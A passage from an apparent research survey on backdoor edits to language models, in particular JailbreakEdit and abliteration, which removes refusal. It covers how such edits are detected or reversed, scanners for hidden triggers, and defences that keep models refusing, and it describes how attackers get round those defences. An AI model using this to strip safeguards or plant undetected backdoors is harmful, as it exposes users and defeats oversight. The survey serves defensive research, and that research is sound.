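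A defender who decodes "Glasgow" from an edit still doesn't know what the model now places in Glasgow. A separate classifier that chose among 30 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces or employers, was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL but only 27% on Llama-3. The decoder was also trained on edits to the original matrix, which the defender doesn't have. The defender could train it on edits to the suspect matrix instead, but every example would then also contain the unknown edit.

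The defender must also find out whether a model has been edited, and in which matrix. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, ROME pushes more than 80% of a matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows conspicuously similar. In Llama-3, the pushes are evenly divided between two opposite directions, so the rows don't show this similarity. Youssef and colleagues also tried a more general test. They dropped between 0 and 15 components, had the model continue the same 100 passages of ordinary text each time, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original, while Llama-3 produced 1.84 and 1.36. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell from these averages how many clean models would look edited.

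The decoder's success also depends on the editing method. It identified 91% of the answers inserted with MEMIT on Qwen2.5 and 66% on Mistral 7B, but under 3% of those inserted with AlphaEdit, which is designed to disturb ordinary text less.

### One mask for many edits

Dropping components treats each edited matrix separately. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether deleting the same individual weights would undo many different edits. Their mask is a table of ones and zeros the same shape as the edited matrix, and each zero deletes one weight. They trained one mask per model on 3,000 ROME edits. The training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the inserted one, deleted few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original's.

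On 1,700 edits not used in training, the mask made the original answer more probable than the inserted one in 82% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 79% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and 68% on Qwen2.5-7B. A stricter test required the model's top prediction to match the original model's, and the rates were 77%, 72% and 66%. The mask deleted 10% of the matrix's weights in the first two models and 15% in the third. It did worse on kinds of fact absent from its training, especially in Llama-3.2, where it reversed 59% of these edits.

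The mask's effect on ordinary text also varied between models. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. ROME raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask brought it back down to 25.7. In Llama-3.2, the edits raised perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.59, and the mask raised it further, to 10.14.

They conclude that these edits suppress the original fact without erasing it. On their account, the edited MLP produces an abnormally strong signal for the new answer, and later attention layers pass it on, which drowns out the original answer. Later MLPs continue to process much the same information as before. The researchers call this "overattention". The mask removed the excess contribution from attention and left the later MLPs' contributions largely unchanged. When they kept the mask in place while making new edits, the edits'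 success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

The mask restored facts that were not used to create it, which is good evidence that the original information survives elsewhere in the model. The evidence about attention is harder to interpret because, as with JailbreakEdit, the edited MLP can affect the answer only through attention. Any successful edit should therefore raise attention's contribution, and any successful repair should lower it. Holmov and colleagues also call the shared mechanism necessary for editing, but more than a third of the new edits succeeded with the mask in place. Repeating the test with the same number of weights deleted at random would show how much of the drop in successful edits comes from editing a damaged matrix.

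Training the mask requires the original model, so a recipient without it couldn't make one. A developer could train the mask and publish it for people who receive altered copies.

### Counting edits with both versions in hand

An auditor who has both versions of the weights can usually work out how many facts were edited in a batch. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that this number generally equals the rank of the difference between the two versions. The auditor can find the rank by counting the difference's nonzero singular values, ignoring tiny ones caused by rounding.

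The difference can also be used to identify what the edits target. In ROME's formula, the row is proportional to (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so multiplying it by C, the record of ordinary keys, gives the direction of the key k. Sun and colleagues compared directions recovered this way with the keys the model computes for a list of candidate subjects. In batches of 10 to 100 edits on three models, this identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on average, provided the subjects were on the list. They present this mainly as a privacy risk, since a company might use edits to delete personal data, but they also suggest that auditors could use it to check what an update changed.

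JailbreakEdit changes the answers to hundreds of requests, but its weight difference has rank one because the rank counts key-value pairs and the edit writes only one. An auditor who saw only the rank might dismiss the edit as a minor correction. The recovered key would be more informative, because for JailbreakEdit it reflects the trigger, and the auditor could compare it with the keys of candidate strings. Sun and colleagues tested their method only on edits to facts.

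### From facts to jailbreaks

JailbreakEdit uses ROME's formula, so it could leave the same kind of trace. Whether it does depends on how large the edit is compared with the matrix's own components, and the results for factual edits don't establish that. Even among those edits, the similarity to the first component ranged from 0.98 to 0.20 across models. SteerEdit changes several layers and, like AlphaEdit, uses a constraint that protects ordinary text, so the poor results on AlphaEdit may be more relevant to it than the results on ROME.

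Success would also need to be defined differently for a jailbreak edit. A decoder can learn to output the one short answer of an inserted fact, but a jailbreak edit has no single answer, and the most useful thing to recover would be the trigger. Youssef and colleagues could check a repair by looking at one token, whereas a defender against a jailbreak would have to check whole replies to many kinds of request.

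Abliteration should leave a trace in the smallest singular values, because the edited matrices can no longer write along the refusal direction. If an original matrix could write in every direction, the edited one gains a singular value of zero, or nearly zero after rounding. The same direction is missing from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which would be an unlikely coincidence in an unedited model. An auditor could look for this pattern without the original weights, but could not use it to restore them. For example, erasing the second coordinate of diag(3,2,1) gives diag(3,0,1). The auditor can tell from the zero which direction is missing, but not that the erased value was 2.

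### Scanners for hidden triggers

Other methods look for the backdoor itself, regardless of how the weights were changed, but they look for different signs of it. For example, a scanner that searches for a suspicious fixed reply may miss a jailbreak backdoor, which doesn't produce one.

Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack relies on the suspect model having memorised some of its poisoned training examples. It samples text from the model in the hope that these examples reappear, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's outputs and attention in characteristic ways. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when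 triggered, a behaviour more varied than a fixed reply.

Memorised examples don't always appear so easily in sampled text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. Looking for memorised examples seems even less suitable for JailbreakEdit, which doesn't train the model on poisoned text and so gives it no such examples to memorise.

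The same paper's own method compares two models' activations to find groups of prompts that the suspect model processes unusually. In models with planted jailbreak triggers, harmful requests were among the most unusual groups, so this is one of the more relevant tests for jailbreaks. But in an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model, the largest outlier was a group of politically sensitive prompts about China, which the paper attributes to deliberate censorship in training. A real and important outlier therefore isn't necessarily an attacker's backdoor.

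In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) looked for direct edits to a few neurons that make an AI agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They trained a simple classifier on five measurements of the weights, such as whether any neuron's weights are unusually large. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes earlier detectors based on the mean, spread and extremes of a model's weights, and on singular values. Zeng and colleagues also had two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect each model for up to two hours. None of these detectors received a clean copy for comparison. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested another scanner that can work without one.

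| Scanner | Backdoored models identified | Clean models wrongly identified as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack, fixed replies | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues, classifier | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |

Several of the low false-alarm rates are weak evidence that a scanner works well. Tanveer's scanner marked all 17 clean models "suspicious", along with the backdoored model it failed to identify, so it cleared none. GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of those 103, but also cleared 47 edited models. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

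Zeng and colleagues' classifier has a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, which would be a serious problem on a large platform. If 10 of 10,000 models were edited, it would catch about 9 of them and flag about 970 clean ones. Its detection rate may also be lower on other edits and base models, because every edited model in the test used the same family of edits and the same three base models as the training data. These edits produce fixed commands, so the test didn't measure how well the classifier detects jailbreak edits.

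A copy of the base model makes more precise methods possible. Watch the Weights, for example, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and takes the top singular vectors of the difference at each layer. It then flags prompts whose activations point unusually strongly along these vectors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that, on models backdoored by fine-tuning or poisoned human feedback, the method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

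Petrowitsch and colleagues translated such vectors into words to see whether the words name the hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model to plant five backdoors, including one that made it comply with harmful requests, and tested them in 12 settings. In 11 of these, their best method placed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten. The scoring requires knowing the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it in the list, so this is not yet a detection rate.

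Control models were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in these controls. For example, one method ranked the trigger highly whether or not it activated anything. If a suspect model is compared only with its base model, harmless fine-tuning can therefore look like a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar problem with its own detector. The detector raised no false alarms on clean models trained in the same way as those used to set its threshold, but it flagged two of six clean models in a test where some had been trained at a different speed. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still found every backdoored model in that test.

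Petrowitsch and colleagues note that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, so no scanner can find them all. *Patcher* (2026) describes a repair method for jailbreak backdoors that starts from a single reported harmful answer instead of a scan. It locates the trigger in the prompt that produced the answer, then changes the model to disable the backdoor. This avoids searching thousands of mostly clean models, but the repair can begin only after the backdoor has worked at least once and someone has noticed.

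## Models built to keep refusing after an edit

Signatures and scanners don't stop someone from editing their own copy of a model. Since 2025, several groups have tried to produce models that keep refusing after abliteration, the edit that erases the refusal direction. Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* that developers have to apply such a defence before they first release a model, because an attacker who can still get the unprotected weights will edit those instead.

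### Refusals that begin with an explanation

Ordinary refusals are short and nearly always start the same way. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one easily removed signal. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer answers that give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why the request is unethical. They also included 5,711 harmless requests with normal answers to keep the models helpful.

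The table shows how many of 550 harmful questions each model refused after abliteration, and how the retraining and the edit affected MMLU scores.

| Model | Refusals after abliteration: ordinary | Refusals after abliteration: retrained | MMLU: ordinary | MMLU: retrained | MMLU: retrained, then abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
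| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Before the edit, the ordinary models refused 93% to 100% of the questions, and abliteration lowered their refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points. The retrained models started at 100% and lost at most 9 points. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by up to 1.3 points. In two of the retrained models, abliteration then lowered the score by more than it did in the ordinary versions. The retrained Llama 2, for example, lost 4.6 points, while the ordinary one lost 0.7. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal had become more entangled with general ability. That would help a defender, because an attacker wants a model that is still useful. The researchers did not measure how often the retrained models refuse harmless requests.

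A judge model labelled each reply safe or unsafe, so a garbled reply could count as a refusal. This matters most for Llama 2, because 10.9% of the retrained model's replies were incoherent after abliteration. If safety and coherence were measured on the same replies, at least about 82% were still both safe and coherent.

It is less certain that the longer refusals caused the improvement. The study compared the retrained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on short refusals to the same requests, so the extra safety training may explain part of the improvement. Timing could also matter, because abliteration usually relies on activations from just before the reply. An ordinary model is about to refuse at that point, while the retrained models are about to describe the topic and refuse only later.

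### Training against a simulated edit

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests whether defences against fine-tuning on harmful data also protect against abliteration. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, but abliteration involves no fine-tuning and so avoids this damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration succeeded on 73% of harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection with SEAM and 85% without it. TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, kept the rate to 26%, but the resulting model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original. TAR's resistance was also unreliable, as abliteration succeeded against it 83% of the time in a second experiment on the same model and collection.

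These rates are higher than a single edited model would reach, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as jailbroken if any of dozens of edited versions answered it. With one version chosen in advance, the rate against SEAM was 58% instead of 73%.

Their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies the edit during training. Each step abliterates a temporary copy of the model and measures how likely the copy is to continue a harmful answer. It then adjusts the original weights to make such continuations less likely, while a second objective trains the unedited model to keep refusing.

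ART makes abliteration less effective but does not prevent it. On the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, while fine-tuning attacks succeeded about as often with ART (76.8%) as without it (76.6%). When ART was added to TAR, the success rates were 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning.

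### Replacing the signal with aliases

Truong's defence, AMRA, tries to stop the attacker from finding the direction. It changes the matrices that write the refusal signal to the residual stream so that they write small random vectors, called aliases, instead. It then adjusts the later matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to an alias roughly as they did to the original signal. AMRA calculates these changes without further training.

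As a toy example with two coordinates, suppose a harmful request adds (4, 0) to the stream, and a later matrix row (1, 0) multiplies it to give 4. The defence replaces the signal with (0.1, −0.2) and the row with (8, −16). The result is still 0.8 + 3.2 = 4, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the stream has shrunk from a length of 4 to about 0.22. The new row also greatly amplifies anything else in the stream that points the same way, so the defence could disturb other abilities.

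Truong measured refusal with a score that can be negative and is not a percentage. Higher scores mean more refusal.

| Model | Undefended: before and after abliteration | With aliases: before and after abliteration | GSM8K: undefended and with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03, 5.69 | 10.24, 7.85 | 70.2%, 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12, −16.01 | 7.20, −1.31 | 56.2%, 33.6% |

Aliases raised the score after abliteration by 2.2 points on Llama and 14.7 on Gemma. But Gemma's score was still negative, and the model lost two fifths of its performance on school mathematics, which Truong attributes to the larger edits that the defence made to Gemma. Llama's score stayed well above zero even without the defence, so this version of abliteration may not have worked well on it. The success rates that Truong reports seem to describe the models before abliteration, so we can't tell how many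 harmful requests the defended models would answer after it.

### Planting a decoy

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives the attacker a stronger but misleading signal. It rewires a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little, so that they write a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction when the refusal signal is present. The difference between average activations then points mainly towards this decoy, so the attacker erases the wrong direction.

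Suppose the difference has a refusal part of length 2 and a decoy part of length 10. If a later layer writes a vector purely along the refusal direction, erasing the attacker's estimate removes only 2²/(2² + 10²), or about 4%, of that vector.

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the refusal signal such an edit can reach. For an attacker who erases the k strongest directions,

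overlap ≤ ρ_R / (s − ρ)

- The overlap is 0 if the erased directions are at right angles to those that control refusal, and 1 if the two sets share a direction.
- s is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy.
- ρ is the strength of everything else in the difference between harmful and harmless activations, and must be smaller than s.
- ρ_R is the part of this remainder that lies along the refusal directions.

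With s = 23, ρ = 3 and ρ_R = 2, the overlap is at most 2/20 = 0.1. Protecting against an attacker who erases more directions requires more decoys. If their total strength is fixed, each of k equal decoys has only 1/√k of it. Four decoys would have a strength of 11.5 each, and the limit on the overlap would rise to 2/8.5, or about 0.24. In the experiments, more varied decoys also protected better against an edit that erased many directions but worse against one that erased a single direction.

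On Llama-3-8B, decoys lowered the success rate of standard abliteration from 85.1% to 1.8%. Against an automated tool that searches for the most effective edit, they lowered it from 88.7% to 18%. The model's MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of safe but harmful-looking prompts that it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Each run of the defence takes about two minutes on one GPU, so developers could apply it to every new release.

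However, the formula applies to one fixed set of measurements, and an attacker can adapt. When Muhamed and colleagues simulated an adaptive attacker, the success rate reached 65%. Even the best of the trained defences in that test allowed a 58% success rate.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, the newest of these defences, neither disguises the signal nor adds a false one. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction abliteration would erase. They measure separation as

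separation = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, the separation is 64/8 = 8. Moving the averages to 6.5 and 5.5 reduces it to 1/8 = 0.125. Each training step selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate and adjusts the weights to bring them closer together.

A model could achieve this by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but then it would stop refusing. Brugere and colleagues therefore also train the model to keep its original refusals and its normal answers to harmless requests, and to refuse even when its reply already begins with agreement. Refusal must then depend on something other than the direction the attacker measures.

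In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one along this direction 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% after it, which is about chance. After training, a second direction still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Erasing it didn't restore harmful answers, although doing so had partly worked on the undefended model. The second direction seems to track the content of the request rather than the decision to refuse, a distinction similar to the one Zhao and colleagues drew between harmfulness and refusal.

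The overlap accounts for only part of the protection. After standard abliteration, Qwen2.5-7B had a StrongREJECT harm score (from 0 to 1) of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. When Brugere and colleagues removed the separation term from INSEP's training objective, the score was 0.38, less than half the undefended level. When they removed only the training on agreeing openings, it was 0.27.

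### Seven defences against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks. Four were weight edits related to abliteration, and the fifth was prefilling, in which the attacker writes an agreeing opening for the model to continue.

A low harm score can be misleading, because a model that produces nonsense or refuses everything also gives no harmful help. The researchers therefore combined several measures into one:

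overall score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and harmless requests not refused) × (share of MMLU kept)

Directness is the share of replies that address the request, and the share of MMLU kept can't exceed 1. With INSEP, Qwen2.5-7B had a mean harm score of 0.075, didn't refuse 93.6% of harmless requests, and kept its full MMLU score, so its overall score was about 0.87. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

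| Defence | What it does | Mean harm | Overall score | Overall score, strongest attack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | makes activations overlap | 0.083 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| AMRA (seven models) | replaces the refusal signal with aliases | 0.162 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| LAT | trains against disturbed activations | 0.225 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Representation Rerouting | diverts activations linked to harmful answers | 0.308 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
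| ART | trains against simulated abliteration | 0.352 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Booster | resists harmful fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| None | | 0.499 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| ReFAT | trains with the refusal direction erased | 0.586 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

AMRA has the second-lowest harm score but one of the lowest overall scores. With AMRA, Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the request. LAT made the 1-billion-parameter Llama model refuse more than 85% of harmless requests. ART often made the same model evasive: in a sample of its replies to 500 harmful requests, 163 were non-answers, such as a claim not to understand.

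INSEP's main drawback is also over-refusal, which was tested on harmless prompts, many of them chosen because they look harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP raised the refusal rate only from 5.1% to 6.4%, but on Phi-4 the rate was 21.7%. No undefended model refused more than 10.3% of these prompts.

Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the overall score on which it ranks first. They ran the rival defences with default settings. When they searched for better settings for the rivals on Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's score rose from 0.42 to 0.74 and Representation Rerouting's from 0.46 to 0.76. INSEP had scored 0.86 without any search, so poor tuning doesn't explain its whole lead. The comparison does not include extended refusals or decoys.

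ReFAT's effectiveness can depend heavily on the model and the version of the defence. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, it was worse than no defence on average. Muhamed and colleagues tested a publicly released Llama-3-8B trained with ReFAT. Standard abliteration succeeded only 4.4% of the time, but the model answered only 60.4% of safe prompts. When they trained ReFAT versions of other models themselves, abliteration's success rate ranged from 0% to 58%.

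### Why a different edit may still work

Aliases, decoys and INSEP are all meant to spoil an attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. None of them can make refusal independent of the activations, because a model that refuses some requests and answers others has to process them differently somewhere. Even if a defence hides that difference from one measurement, an attacker may still find it with another, or with a search that doesn't estimate a direction.

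A defence's performance can vary greatly between attacks. In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, LAT's mean harm score was 0.043 against one edit of the abliteration family and 0.506 against another. INSEP was more consistent, with averages between 0.036 and 0.113 for the five attacks, but a more flexible attacker raised its worst-case harm on the small Llama model to 0.328. Broader training reduced this to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, and they describe INSEP as making attacks harder, not impossible.

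Fine-tuning is a more serious problem for all seven defences. After a short run of harmful fine-tuning, the small Llama model had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence, and none of the other defences did much better. Someone who has a copy of the model and can fine-tune it therefore has little reason to use abliteration. The defences are more useful against people who rely on ready-made abliteration tools.

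JailbreakEdit inserts a vector optimised to produce agreement, without estimating the refusal direction. A decoy might not mislead this optimisation, because it depends on the model's output and not on the difference between average activations. None of the five papers reports a test against an inserted, optimised vector. Brugere and colleagues list the attacks used in earlier defence papers, of which the closest to JailbreakEdit are backdoors and representation engineering, a family of activation-steering methods.

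Training a model to refuse after an agreeing opening could still help against JailbreakEdit, whose objective rewards only the opening. With INSEP, the mean harm score under prefilling fell from 0.339 to 0.036. A model trained this way might respond to JailbreakEdit with more safety fallbacks and less real help. But JailbreakEdit's inserted vector stays in the model's activations after the opening, and ordinary prefilling doesn't reproduce this effect, so success against prefilling doesn't show that the training would work against JailbreakEdit.

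### Are newer models harder to edit?

If developers were adopting effective defences, newer releases should keep more of their refusals after an edit. Young compared older and newer models and found that the newer ones did not consistently keep more refusals after direction-based edits. Young also tested an edit found by searching directly for weight changes that make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones. The table shows how many percentage points more often the newer release in each pair refused harmful requests.

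| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits, average | Edit without a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Some newer models refused more often before the edit, so a higher refusal rate afterwards doesn't necessarily mean the edit worked less well. The newer Mistral model, for example, started 18 points higher than its predecessor but ended about level with it.

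Olmo-3.1 resists direction-based edits better than its predecessor did, but it is no more resistant to the other edit. It refused 58% of harmful requests after the average direction-based edit and 11% after the other edit. An evaluator who tried only direction-based edits would conclude that Olmo-3.1 was much better protected than its predecessor.

When Young repeated the searches on the two smallest models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point difference in the last row disappeared.

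Young limited both the length of each search and how far an edit could change the model's answers to harmless prompts. People who share edited models publicly don't have to follow either limit. A publicly shared edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's most effective edit. For Olmo-3.1, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. The average scores of both public copies on ability tests stayed within a point of the originals.
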